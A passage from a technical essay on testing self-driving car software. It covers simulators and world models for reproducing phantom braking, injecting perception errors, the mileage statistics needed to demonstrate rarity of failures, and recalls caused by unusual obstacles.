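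These scenes look worse the farther the virtual camera moves from the recorded path, but phantom braking is an unusually favourable case because a car that brakes in its lane stays on that path and only reaches each point later. The bridge's shadow is stored as dark colour on the road, so it should look much as it did in the recording. For the same reason, engineers cannot simply lower the simulated sun to test whether the car would have braked ten minutes later. The reflection is harder to reproduce than the shadow because it moves across the road as the car approaches.

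Night scenes are more difficult because the car's headlights move with the camera, so a patch of road brightens as the car approaches and has no fixed colour to store. *Nighttime Autonomous Driving Scene Reconstruction with Physically-Based Gaussian Splatting* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each blob material properties such as roughness, and models soft, general light separately from the sharp highlights of lamps and reflectors. The researchers tested the method on 11 night scenes from each of two public driving datasets, using seven of every eight frames to build the scene and the eighth to check it.

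On the scenes from Waymo's collection, the new images scored 28.8 decibels for similarity to the real ones, against 28.5 for the best earlier methods. A score of 28.8 corresponds to a typical error of 3.6% of the full brightness range, or about 9 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A dark coat can differ from the road behind it by less than that, although much of the error may be around bright lamps. The test frames also lay between frames used to build the simulation, so the test is weak evidence about views away from the recorded path. Kim and colleagues measured only image similarity, so a detector might still miss different pedestrians in the new images than in the real ones, or report different false cars.

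Other researchers have run driving software on rebuilt images. In *NeuroNCAP* (2024), one system detected objects almost equally well in real and rebuilt images, while another's detection score differed by about 3 points out of 100. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) found that a detector's results on real and rebuilt images agreed better when the rebuilt images looked more like the real ones. This is good evidence that rebuilt scenes work for ordinary objects. But if the software detects a car that isn't there in one real frame out of 10,000, and in none of the rebuilt frames, its average detection score will barely change.

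### Generating a scene with a world model

A learned world model is a neural network that generates new sensor data instead of rebuilding a recording. It is trained on driving video to produce the next frames from the previous ones and the car's latest movements. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one that NVIDIA trained on about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries.

OmniDreams starts from one camera image and a text description of the weather and light. It also receives a simple drawing of the lane lines, signs and road users, with each vehicle shown as a box. The simulator updates this drawing as the car moves. The model uses these inputs and its memory of earlier frames to turn random noise into video. The four-camera version generates 16 frames at a time, covering 0.53 seconds. The car's path is fixed for that period, so a decision to brake cannot take effect until the next batch.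 At 30 metres per second, the car travels 16 metres during each batch.

The drawing contains no shadows or wet patches. Engineers can describe a damp road and a low sun in the text, and the model will generate a plausible version, but they cannot use the text to control exactly where the shadow falls or what the road reflects. They could instead start from a real image that contains the false car, but the model would then have to continue an ambiguous pattern. It might make the pattern disappear too soon or turn it into something that looks like a real car.

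NVIDIA also removed training clips with visible flaws such as chromatic aberration, the coloured fringes a lens can produce. This makes the generated video cleaner, but customers' cameras may produce such flaws, and a false detection may depend on them.

The driverless-taxi company Waymo has a world model that generates both camera images and lidar data (Waymo, 2026). Its engineers can change a scene to evening or night with a text instruction, or add an elephant or a tornado. The model is based on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, so it can draw on video of things Waymo's cars have never encountered. Waymo released demonstrations but no benchmark results or independent evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*.

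Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, presented the company's neural simulator at a computer vision conference in October 2025, in a talk listed as *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). According to a summary by Merritt, who posts news about Tesla, the simulator generates video for all eight of the car's cameras and can add hazards such as a pedestrian. Tesla also uses it to replay past failures and check that new software handles them. This is probably its most useful feature for phantom braking, though it requires a record of the failure. The summary also includes a warning that a model may perform well offline and still fail on the road.

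### What the realism scores measure

NVIDIA compared OmniDreams with NuRec, its simulator based on reconstructed scenes. It ran four driving models through 501 scenes for 20 seconds each and counted collisions and departures from the road. The models ranked in the same order in both simulators. This is too little evidence for NVIDIA's conclusion that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world, because the comparison was with another simulator and three of the four models were the same model with different numbers of cameras. The test would also have missed any phantom braking that didn't lead to a collision.

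NVIDIA also measured the distance between the statistics of generated and real video, where lower is better. The distance rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a run to 268.4 in the last five, so it makes sense for engineers testing the bridge to put it near the start.

Another of NVIDIA's checks could penalize an accurate simulation of the bridge. The company ran a standard vehicle detector on the generated images and compared its detections with the boxes in the drawing. The score falls when the detector misses a listed vehicle or reports one that isn't listed, so OmniDreams would score lower if it correctly generated a shadow that fooled the detector.

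Waabi measures its simulator's realism by repeating a real drive in simulation with the same software and comparing the truck's two trajectories. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, defines the score as (1 − average relative distance) × 100 and reports 99.7%. This is better than comparing overall rates of hard braking. As Urtasun points out, those rates could match even if the simulated truck brakes for false pedestrians in crowds while the real one brakes after misreading scraps of tyre on a highway.

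A simulator can miss phantom braking and still have a high average score. Suppose relative distance means the gap between the real and simulated vehicles at the end of a drive, divided by the distance driven. In the bridge example, the real car loses 7 metres while braking, and another 14 if it takes four seconds to regain its speed. After a 20-second drive, it is 21 metres behind a simulated car that did not brake. That is 3.5% of 600 metres, so the drive scores 96.5%. If one drive in 100 includes such an event and the simulator misses every one, the average over all drives falls by less than 0.04 percentage points.

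Urtasun acknowledges that if a simulation fails to reproduce a false positive that causes hard braking, the simulated trajectory would be very different. But the five drives Waabi shows are lane changes, merges and an exit, with scores from 99.0% to 99.8%. A separate score for drives in which the real truck braked needlessly would be much more informative.

### Can simulation find any failure?

Waymo's claim that its model can generate "virtually any scene" suggests a more ambitious argument: simulation can create any scenario, so it can find any failure. This conclusion needs four premises:

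1. Engineers can express the scenario in the simulator.
2. The simulated sensors respond to it as real ones would.
3. The search through possible scenarios reaches it.
4. The test recognises the resulting behaviour as a failure.

All four conditions must hold for the same fault. Suppose engineers can express 95% of faults of some kind in the simulator, the sensor response is accurate for 40% of those, the search reaches half of the accurately simulated ones, and the test recognises 60% of the resulting failures. The engineers will find about 11% of the faults, even though they can express nearly all of them.

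The strongest premise is that a simulator can express the scenario. A simulator that can generate an elephant can certainly generate a bridge. But engineers usually describe scenarios by their objects, weather and movement, while the bridge fault depends on the exact appearance of an empty stretch of road. They could specify that appearance if they knew it mattered. NVIDIA's engineers had a related problem when they added unusual objects to the first image without adding matching boxes to the drawing. The inputs conflicted and the video often contained errors, so NVIDIA trained another version of the model with some of the boxes removed at random.

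The argument is much weaker for sensor response. In *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images for Testing Autonomous Driving*, Amini and Nejati (2024) used a simulator to test networks trained on real images. Making the simulated images resemble real ones cut the frequency and severity of driving failures by up to 80%, so the simulator's images probably caused many of the original failures. They estimated that the altered images were mostly still as good at revealing faults, but this does not show that the alteration would preserve a rare reflection.

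Software can also give the same output for a real image and its simulated counterpart, but for different reasons. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) looked for small changes to an image that would shift the software's output by a set amount, and mapped where those changes fell. The map might highlight the lane lines in a real image but the sky in its simulated counterpart. The researchers tested ten image generators on three perception functions: steering, finding the drivable area and finding lane lines. Neither the similarity of the images nor the agreement between outputs reliably predicted whether the maps matched.

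The study does not show how often a car detector would be affected, because none of these functions detects vehicles and the maps are only approximations. It suggests how a simulator could match thousands of ordinary drives and still fail to reproduce the braking at the bridge. The software might rely on different parts of the image in simulation than on the real road, with no effect on its output until the real road produces an unusual pattern.

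Simulation can reproduce a false detection when researchers know its physical cause and model it. *MirrorGuard* (2026) studies mirrors that make lidar report an object where there is none. In simulated drives along a straight route, the tracker in Autoware, an open-source driving system, reported the reflection as a car on most drives. In real recordings, one detector labelled it a car in 13 of 216 scans and another did so in 4. The simulated result counts drives, each containing many scans, while the real one counts single scans, so the two do not show whether the simulator exaggerated the effect. The false car did appear in both simulation and real recordings, which no one has shown for a bridge shadow at dusk.

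Developers can vary the height of the sun, the shine of the road and the camera noise in simulation so that the real combination falls somewhere in the range. The simulator then may not need to match the road exactly, provided it models every effect that matters. If it doesn't model lens flare, for example, varying the road surface won't reproduce it.

The more properties of a simulated scene are varied, the longer it takes to find a combination that triggers phantom braking. Ten settings for each of six properties give a million versions of one bridge. More efficient methods for finding rare failures still need some sign that the search is getting closer to one.

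Many benchmarks would give the bridge drive a full score despite the phantom braking. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a score equal to the completion rate minus the collision and off-road rates, so a car that brakes for the false car and then drives on loses no points. The same paper uses HUGSIM, a simulator whose score includes comfort, so it may penalise the braking if it is hard enough. But a comfort score cannot distinguish needless braking from equally hard braking for a real car.

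Engineers can use a simulator to test whether a perception error caused phantom braking, because the simulator has a correct list of everything on the virtual road. If the planner is separate from the detector, they can run it twice, first with the detector's list and then with the correct one. If the car brakes only in the first run, the cause is a perception error. This does not work for a fault in the planner itself, which might brake for a harmless plastic bag in both runs.

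Even when a test recognises needless braking, it may misjudge the danger. In the AlpaSim tests that *Lao Siji* (2026) uses to evaluate an adapted version of the driver-assistance software openpilot, the other road users repeat their recorded movements, so a truck will not respond when the car ahead brakes. If the truck is 15 metres behind and braking puts the car 21 metres behind where it would otherwise have been, the truck will hit it, though a real driver might have braked in time. In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither recorded traffic nor simple rules capture how real drivers respond to one another.

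### Putting the false car in by hand

Developers can avoid simulating the camera by adding perception errors directly to the planner's input. The simulator starts with the correct object list, and a perception error model alters it before the planner receives it. *CoPEM* (2022) writes this as perceived world = real world + error. To reproduce the bridge event, engineers would add a stopped car 130 metres ahead to the list and remove it two seconds later. They could repeat the test with a truck close behind, or with a planner that brakes gently until it has a clearer view.

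Some error models cannot reproduce phantom braking caused by a false detection. The one described in *PEM* (2023) calculates errors only for objects already in the scene, so it can move or delete an object but cannot add a false car to an empty road.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction where five other vehicles had right of way. They injected an error into just over half of the simulations. The six types of error included missed vehicles, delayed information and non-existent vehicles. The non-existent vehicles significantly increased the odds of a collision, so false detections can be dangerous even when nobody is following. The researchers scored collisions and the distance to the nearest vehicle, and did not count needless braking as a failure in itself.

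The timing of these errors also differed from the bridge example. The researchers either decided at random in every 14.5-millisecond cycle whether to inject the error, or kept it for the whole run. The false car at the bridge lasts two seconds, or about 138 cycles. A planner that ignores brief flickers and copes with a permanent obstacle might still respond badly to a two-second one.

A more realistic approach is to learn the errors from a real detector. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) trained a model to imitate three camera-based detectors on recorded drives, including their false positives. They then searched for plausible errors that would make a planner choose a path leading to a collision within three seconds. For one detector, the share of scenes with such a path rose from 3.36% to 6.20%. The researchers deliberately chose bad cases, so this increase does not estimate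 what would happen in ordinary driving. Some of the errors caused sudden braking, but the researchers again counted only collisions.

EMPERROR receives the true objects and a map, but no information about the sun or how wet the road is. It can learn that false cars tend to appear in certain places or near certain objects, but not that they appear under bridges on damp evenings, so engineers cannot use it to discover the trigger. Error injection is also hard to apply to an end-to-end network, which may have no object list to alter. Hanselmann and colleagues suggest altering the network's internal signals instead, but leave this to future work.

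For a system with a separate planner, error injection is still the best way to find out how dangerous it would be if the detector reported a car that isn't there. It does not show how often this will happen, because engineers choose the rate in the simulation, whether one false detection every 1,000 miles or every 100,000. To find the real rate, they need to count false detections over real miles.

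## Rare events and how many miles it takes to see them

False detections are easy to count on real roads if one happens every 1,000 miles. If one happens every 10 million miles, a pilot program will probably end before engineers see any, while a large fleet is likely to have one within weeks.

### Rare, unknown and out of distribution

A situation is rare if it seldom occurs on the road, and unknown if the engineers have not identified it. It is out of distribution if it differs from the network's training data. Snow is out of distribution for a network trained only in California, but in Norway it is neither rare nor unknown. An overturned truck is rare but not unknown, since any engineer can think of one.

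A situation can also be rare without being out of distribution. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, point out that training data can come from the right conditions and still contain hardly any examples of a valid but infrequent situation. Software that monitors for changed conditions would correctly report no change. However, *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that some rare cases are easy for a network even if they never appeared in development. For example, most detectors would probably recognise a bright pink van.

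The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. BSI, the British standards body, describes these as hazards from a system's performance limits, while a separate standard covers faults. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas (ISO, 2022).

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A steel plate that the car drives over normally in tests | A steel plate that makes the car brake in tests |
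| Unknown | An odd shadow that nobody has tested and the car ignores | A reflection that nobody has tested and that makes the car brake |

A scenario's area depends on the software as well as the road. Once engineers discover the reflection, the scenario becomes known, and once they fix the fault, it stops being hazardous. A later update can make it hazardous again without anyone noticing. According to Ansys' *What is SOTIF*, the priority is to discover unknown hazardous scenarios.

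Engineers cannot test unknown scenarios one by one, as they can known ones, but the standard still requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists exploratory driving and long-term fleet tests among the standard's recommended methods, and both depend on driving enough miles.

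### What a clean test proves

Suppose a failure happens at an average rate of λ per mile, and each occurrence is independent of the others. The number of failures in *n* miles then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing none is

P(0) = e^(−λ*n*).

Setting the probability of no failures in *n* miles to 5% gives a failure rate of λ = −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n* per mile. After *n* miles without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. A system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of driving those miles without a failure, but the 95% is not the probability that the system is good enough.

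A pilot of 1 million miles in which a failure never occurs shows only that the failure probably happens less than once per 333,000 miles. If it happens once per 10 million miles, there is a probability of e^(−0.1), or about 90%, that it won't occur during the pilot. Engineers would need 30 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, covers 600,000 miles a day. It matches the pilot's mileage in 40 hours and encounters the failure every 17 days on average, even if it runs the same software as the pilot. The gaps between failures vary, so the fleet has a 37% chance of going 17 days without one, but only a 5% chance of going 50 days.

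These figures assume a constant failure rate, unchanged software, and the same mix of roads, weather and traffic in testing and deployment. They also assume that someone notices every failure. If engineers recognise only half of them, they need twice the miles. The figures also treat failures as independent, which is doubtful because a failure triggered by one bridge at dusk may recur there every sunny evening and never happen elsewhere. A pilot whose routes include no such bridge would miss the failure however long it ran.

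ISO 21448 uses the same kind of calculation in an example about false automatic emergency braking. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the example requires the function to brake falsely no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. They also say that raising the confidence from the standard's 67% to 99% multiplies the required distance by 4.6, but their own formula gives 4.2. A factor of 4.6 would fit a starting confidence of 63%.

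A test that allows no failures is hard to pass, even for a good system. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has only a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. To have a 90% chance, its failure rate must be about 1/28 of the limit. If it fails once, the engineers may have to change the software and start again from zero. They cannot extend the test instead, because that gives an inadequate system extra chances to pass by luck. A hundred test cars driving 150 miles a day would take five and a half years to cover 30 million miles, and few companies leave their software unchanged for that long.

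*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) made this problem widely known by applying such arithmetic to injuries and deaths. The human rate is roughly one death per 100 million miles, so by the 3/*n* bound, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that it matches human drivers. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) calculates that this would take 100 cars driving around the clock more than 12 years, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks.

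Comparing two death rates precisely takes much longer. To estimate a rate to within 5%, researchers would need data on about 1,500 deaths, or 150 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock estimated the miles needed at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions, and concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety. Only fleets that companies have already released are large enough to provide that evidence quickly.

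Liu and Feng (2022) called a related problem the "curse of rarity". Dangerous events are rare and driving involves a huge number of variables, so most driving data contains very little information about those events. In the published version, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), they prove that if one training example in a million is useful, including all the ordinary examples can make the variance of the estimates that guide learning a million times larger. They describe this growth as exponential in rarity, but they measure rarity by the number of zeros in the probability, so making the useful examples ten times rarer makes the variance ten times larger.

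### A thousand kinds of failure

Liu and Feng argue that the main difficulty is that dangerous events are rare, and that a long-tailed distribution is not essential to the problem. That is reasonable when the question is how many miles it takes to observe one event, but the shape of the distribution matters a great deal when engineers try to fix the problems they find.

Suppose a system has 1,000 kinds of failure, each happening on average once per 100 million miles. Together they cause one failure per 100,000 miles, or about ten in a pilot of 1 million miles. Each kind has only a 1% chance of appearing in the pilot, so nearly all ten failures will be of different kinds. If the engineers fix all ten, about 990 kinds remain and the failure rate falls by about 1%.

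The 1-million-mile pilot would also produce about ten failures if the system had only one kind of failure, happening about once every 100,000 miles. A single fix would then remove the whole risk. The table gives averages for a pilot of this length.

| Kinds of failure | Each happens once per | Failures | Kinds seen | Kinds seen exactly once | Risk removed by fixing every kind seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
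| 1 | 100,000 miles | 10 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 1 million miles | 10 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 100 million miles | 10 | 9.95 | 9.9 | 1% |

A company that reports only ten failures, all fixed, has therefore not shown how much safer its cars are. If there were 1,000 kinds of failure, the engineers would need about 69 million miles of driving to find half of them and 300 million to find 95%. The fleet of 4,000 cars would cover those distances in four months and 16 months.

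Real systems probably have a few common kinds of failure and many rare ones. Their failure rate can fall quickly at first, as engineers fix the common kinds, and then level off. Extrapolating from the early months would then underestimate the failure rate in later months.

The example also assumes that each change fixes only one kind of failure. This may be too pessimistic, because retraining a network on ten false detections could prevent hundreds of similar ones. Liu and Feng point out that people typically learn to drive in less than 100 hours, so a driver doesn't need a separate lesson for every rare situation. But retraining can create new failures, and engineers would need more miles of driving to find those.

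### What one-off failures reveal

Engineers don't know how many kinds of failure a system has. They can still estimate how much of the risk comes from kinds they haven't seen, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If they have recorded *N* failures, and *f*₁ of these are the only examples of their kind, the Good–Turing estimate is

P(next failure is of a new kind) ≈ *f*₁/*N*.

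This is because a recorded failure would have been new to someone who had seen all the others only if it was the sole example of its kind. Of the *N* failures in the record, *f*₁ are sole examples, so the share that would have been new is *f*₁/*N*. In the table, the estimates are 0%, 37% and 99%, which match the risk left after the engineers fix everything they have seen.

Ten failures are too few for a precise estimate. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) cites a bound by the statistician Herbert Robbins, under which the average squared error is at most 1/*N*. The typical error could therefore be as large as about 32 percentage points with ten failures, and about 3 with 1,000. Still, if nearly every failure in a pilot is the first of its kind, engineers have good reason to expect many more kinds.

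*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the estimate to software release decisions. The estimate is conservative only on average, although the paper calls it a conservative upper bound. In the paper's simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true risk in only 53% of samples.

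These estimates also require a record of every encounter. If engineers keep one report of each fault and delete the duplicates, every kind of fault appears to have happened only once, and the estimate is always 100%.

The result also depends on how engineers divide failures into kinds. Ten cases of braking for shadows could be one kind with ten examples, or ten kinds that differ in the road, the weather and the height of the sun. Pal and colleagues show this effect with data from wearable motion sensors. When they divided 14 activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, they got 78 categories, and the share of situations with too few examples rose. For driving failures, it is sensible to count the ten cases as one kind if the same fix works for all of them.

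The estimate applies only to the source of the recorded failures. *STADS* (2018) brought the method to fuzzing, in which a program feeds random inputs to software to make it fail. The method estimates the chance that the next random input will reveal something new, which can be very different from the chance that a customer will. Similarly, an estimate based on simulator failures holds only for that simulator, and one based on failures in a sunny pilot city doesn't cover driving in snow.

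Fixing a fault can also expose others. If a car always stops at the entrance to a roundabout, engineers won't see the mistakes it would make inside until they fix that fault, and its driving record from before the fix may not help predict them.

### Making rare events common in simulation

Simulation can speed up the search by making dangerous situations more common than they are on the road. Engineers can correct for this with importance sampling, which gives each simulated scenario a weight:

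P(failure) ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ) × F(*x*ᵢ), where *w*(*x*) = P(*x*)/*q*(*x*).

Here *n* is the number of runs, P(*x*) is the probability of scenario *x* on the road, and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test. F(*x*) is 1 if the car fails and 0 if it does not. If a scenario is 1,000 times more common in the test than on the road, each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one encounter in 100,000, the car crashes in 10% of those, and it never crashes otherwise. The crash probability is then one in a million per encounter. To estimate it with a standard error of 10% of its value, engineers would need about 100 million ordinary runs. If they make half the runs dangerous cut-ins and weight each crash by 0.00002 to correct for the oversampling, about 1,900 runs are enough.

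Well-designed methods save more runs as failures become rarer. If the failure probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, ordinary sampling needs 1,000 times as many runs. *Safe Start* (2026) explains that with well-designed methods, the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. In this example, it would roughly double.

Such savings are much harder over a long drive with many vehicles, because the weight is a product of ratios, one for each step at which the test changes someone's behaviour. If each step multiplies the average squared weight by 1.1, then 100 steps multiply it by nearly 14,000. A few runs with very large weights then dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng give this as one reason many earlier methods handled only short scenes with few vehicles. The method in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles,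 Part I* (2026) limits the problem by changing the behaviour of only one vehicle at a time.

The calculation is also only as accurate as P(*x*). If dangerous cut-ins are ten times more common than in the model, the estimated risk is ten times too low.

Importance sampling changes how often each scenario in the model appears, but it cannot add scenarios that the model leaves out. If the model describes only the positions and speeds of vehicles, no choice of the sampling distribution *q* will produce a shadow. More runs will make the estimated failure rate more precise, but the estimate will still exclude braking caused by shadows.

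### What the new methods found

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source system Autoware on about 3,500 simulated laps of a test site in Michigan. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. At about one crash every 330 miles, ordinary simulation would also have found failures quickly, so the result doesn't show how well the method works for a system as safe as a human driver.

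*TeraSim* (2025) reports an earlier test of Autoware's planner that produced 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, 2,000 times the human rate. This ratio is higher partly because of the crash rate and partly because the benchmark for human drivers is different.

The Michigan test revealed faults the testers had not known about. In one, Autoware changed its path to avoid a vehicle entering a roundabout and then became stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

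In another, Autoware stopped at a green light for a car on the crossing road because its prediction ignored that car's red light. The simulator reproduced this phantom braking because the fault was in prediction. But the researchers bypassed perception, so their tests could not make Autoware brake for a vehicle that wasn't there. Autoware's manual already described the prediction fault, so it was a known hazard in the terms of ISO 21448, although it was new to the testers.

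The same study included a separate test of 14 driving skills, and Autoware passed six. It passed the section on vehicles cutting in, despite overreacting in 81% of cases, because it only had to avoid a collision to pass.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a much more reliable system, the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. The truck never crashed in 2,000 ordinary simulations of another vehicle cutting in, so the zero-event bound puts its crash probability below 0.15% per run.

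The researchers then used two programs to choose errors in the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. One learned by trial and error to cause collisions, and did so in 94.6% of 300 runs. The other learned to generate varied and more probable errors, and caused collisions in 3.1%. These percentages measure how well the programs search and are not crash rates, because the researchers did not weight the collisions by their probability on the road. The programs could change where the truck perceived a real vehicle, but they couldn't add a false one.

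Other methods choose or generate harder scenarios. In *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025), simulated collision rates rose from 1.7–4.5% to 7.9–20%. This makes testing for collisions between vehicles more efficient, but doesn't by itself give a crash rate for the road.

In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) selected 118 test cases from 55,920 segments of normal human driving and 90 crashes. They weighted the cases to represent the full set and cover its extremes. But they excluded single-vehicle events and kept only segments in which the nearest vehicle stayed within 60 metres, so the 118 cases could not include a car braking for a shadow on an empty highway.

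### Learning from near misses

Near misses happen much more often than crashes, so developers can learn from them without waiting for a crash. One common measure of a near miss is time to collision, which is how soon two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Extreme value theory is a set of statistical methods for fitting the most extreme measurements and extrapolating beyond them.

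Suppose that in 1 million miles the time to collision falls below three seconds 1,000 times, below two seconds 100 times and below one second 10 times. If the pattern continues, it will reach zero, meaning a crash, about once, so engineers can estimate one crash per million miles even if they haven't seen any. Betschinske and colleagues cite work in which such estimates agreed with traffic statistics and needed far fewer miles than a zero-event test.

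The weakness is the assumption that the pattern continues. Betschinske and colleagues also report that the results depend heavily on the choice of measure. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that near misses are reliable for ranking situations by severity but not for estimating the absolute risk of a crash. Many drivers come within 1.5 seconds of a collision and avoid it easily.

Researchers nevertheless apply the method to data from automated vehicles. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reports that Anis and colleagues used such data to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

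Phantom braking can have near misses too, though they may be visible only inside the software. If the threshold for braking is 0.5 and the detector scores a shadow at 0.45, the car almost brakes. Engineers with access to the scores can study how often those scores come close to the threshold.

Another approach is to count how often the software wrongly predicts a collision, then estimate how often such a prediction leads to braking. Suppose the software makes one wrong prediction every 1,000 miles on average. A pilot of 1 million miles would produce about 1,000 of them, and if none led to braking, the true rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives a limit of 3 false brakings per million miles, the same limit the engineers would get by counting false brakings over those miles. This approach helps only if they have extra examples of wrong predictions, for instance from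 older cars, and can show that the new software's wrong predictions are similar.

Severity models reduce the number of test miles needed by estimating how often a usually harmless event causes a serious crash. Suppose a company accepts one serious crash per 100 million miles, and one false braking event in 1,000 causes a serious crash. The company can then accept one false braking event per 100,000 miles. To show that it meets this limit, it needs to drive 300,000 miles without false braking, instead of 300 million miles without a serious crash.

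The closed Tesla case included about 25,900 reports and listed no crashes. If those reports were a fair sample, the same bound would put the chance of a crash below about one in 8,600 per event. But Tesla drivers typically pressed the accelerator, so the figure would not apply to a car with nobody at the wheel. It also would not apply to a car that stopped completely in a freeway lane.

Some failures give no warning. Suppose a network gives a pedestrian in an unusual costume a score of 0.03. The software behaves as though the road were empty, so it doesn't slow down or calculate a time to collision. If the pedestrian jumps clear, the car's list of near misses won't include the encounter. Engineers could find it with another sensor or by watching the video, but only if something gives them a reason to check that moment.

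The roundabout fault in Autoware is similar. The car got stuck only with a particular arrangement of two vehicles, and other arrangements did not produce a milder version of the fault. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) makes the general point that extreme value theory extrapolates from data that leave out every situation that is not a conflict.

If a failure of this kind happens once per 10 million miles, about nine out of ten test programs of 1 million miles will not record it. Near-miss data from those programs will look the same whether or not the software has the fault, so engineers can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/*n* per mile, where *n* is the number of miles driven without a failure.

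## Obstacles the system was not built to expect

Driving software can get unusual obstacles wrong, such as a pedestrian in a strange costume, because its engineers trained and tested it mostly on ordinary ones. The software may fail to recognise the object, recognise it but mishandle the way it is placed or moving, or recognise it correctly but misjudge what it means for the car. These mistakes need different fixes, and several recalls show how easily people could confuse them.

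### Unfamiliar objects, odd arrangements and misread meanings

A detector trained on vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians has no category for a wild boar. Its training data may not include any pictures of one.

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out across a traffic lane and the centre turn lane. A Waymo driverless taxi hit the pickup, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit it too. Waymo explained that its software predicted the pickup's path wrongly because the pickup pointed one way and moved another. Pickups and tow trucks are both common, but the angle between these two was unusual. The second collision suggests that the software would repeat the error in the same situation. Waymo recalled the software in 444 vehicles in February 2024.

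Five months later, also in Phoenix, an empty Waymo was pulling over in an alley when it hit a wooden utility pole that stood at the same level as the roadway. The software had detected the pole but given it a low damage score, meaning that it underestimated how much harm a collision would do. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles in June 2024, corrected the score and added the alley's road edge to its map.

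Cruise recalled 300 vehicles in April 2023 after a similar misinterpretation caused one of its cars to run into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The software had recognised that the bus could bend, but it predicted the rear section's movement from that of the front section, which was no longer in view, even though the rear section was visibly slowing down. Neither company reported any injuries in these collisions.

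A simulator with crude images could have reproduced the collisions with the pickup and the bus, because the faults were in prediction. But someone would first have had to think of simulating a pickup being towed backwards at an angle. For the boar, the quality of the simulated images also matters.

### How a detector treats an object it has no category for

Many detectors give each region of an image a score for every category they were trained on, plus one for background, and turn the scores into probabilities:

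*p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) / Σ e^(*z*ⱼ)

Here *z*ₖ is the score for category *k*. The sum runs over all the categories, so their probabilities always add up to 1, and no category stands for "something else".

Suppose a boar scores 2 for background, 1.5 for pedestrian, 0.5 for car and 0 for truck, which gives probabilities of 51%, 31%, 11% and 7%. The three object types have a combined probability of 49%, but none reaches a threshold of 50% on its own, so the boar is left off the list that the planner receives. If the boar turns and its legs become visible, the pedestrian score might rise to 3. That would raise the probability of a pedestrian to 67%, and the boar would be listed as a pedestrian.

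Training can make a network more likely to miss unusual obstacles. If people labeled only vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in the training images, the network learned to treat any animals or fallen loads in those images as background.

A driving system can often respond correctly to an obstacle it has misclassified. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested driving software in a simulator where animals crossed the road in place of pedestrians. One of the systems, HiP-AD, was more likely to detect an animal as a pedestrian if the animal had clearly visible, human-like legs, and it drew the bounding box around the legs. Deer and zebras were more likely to trigger the right behaviour, while the detectors often misclassified or ignored pigs and crocodiles. Braking for a deer labelled as a pedestrian is the right response, but a prediction that assumes walking pace could be badly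 wrong if the deer runs.

### Detecting anything solid

An occupancy grid can record an obstacle without identifying it. The software divides the space around the car into small cells, perhaps 20 centimetres wide, and estimates the probability that each one contains something solid. Each new measurement multiplies a cell's odds of being occupied by some factor. In an invented example, a laser pulse that bounces back from the cell multiplies the odds by 10, and a pulse that passes straight through halves them. A cell that starts at 1% rises to 9% after one echo, 50% after two and 91% after three. A drop of spray may cause one echo, but a sofa will cause many, so the planner can steer the car around it.

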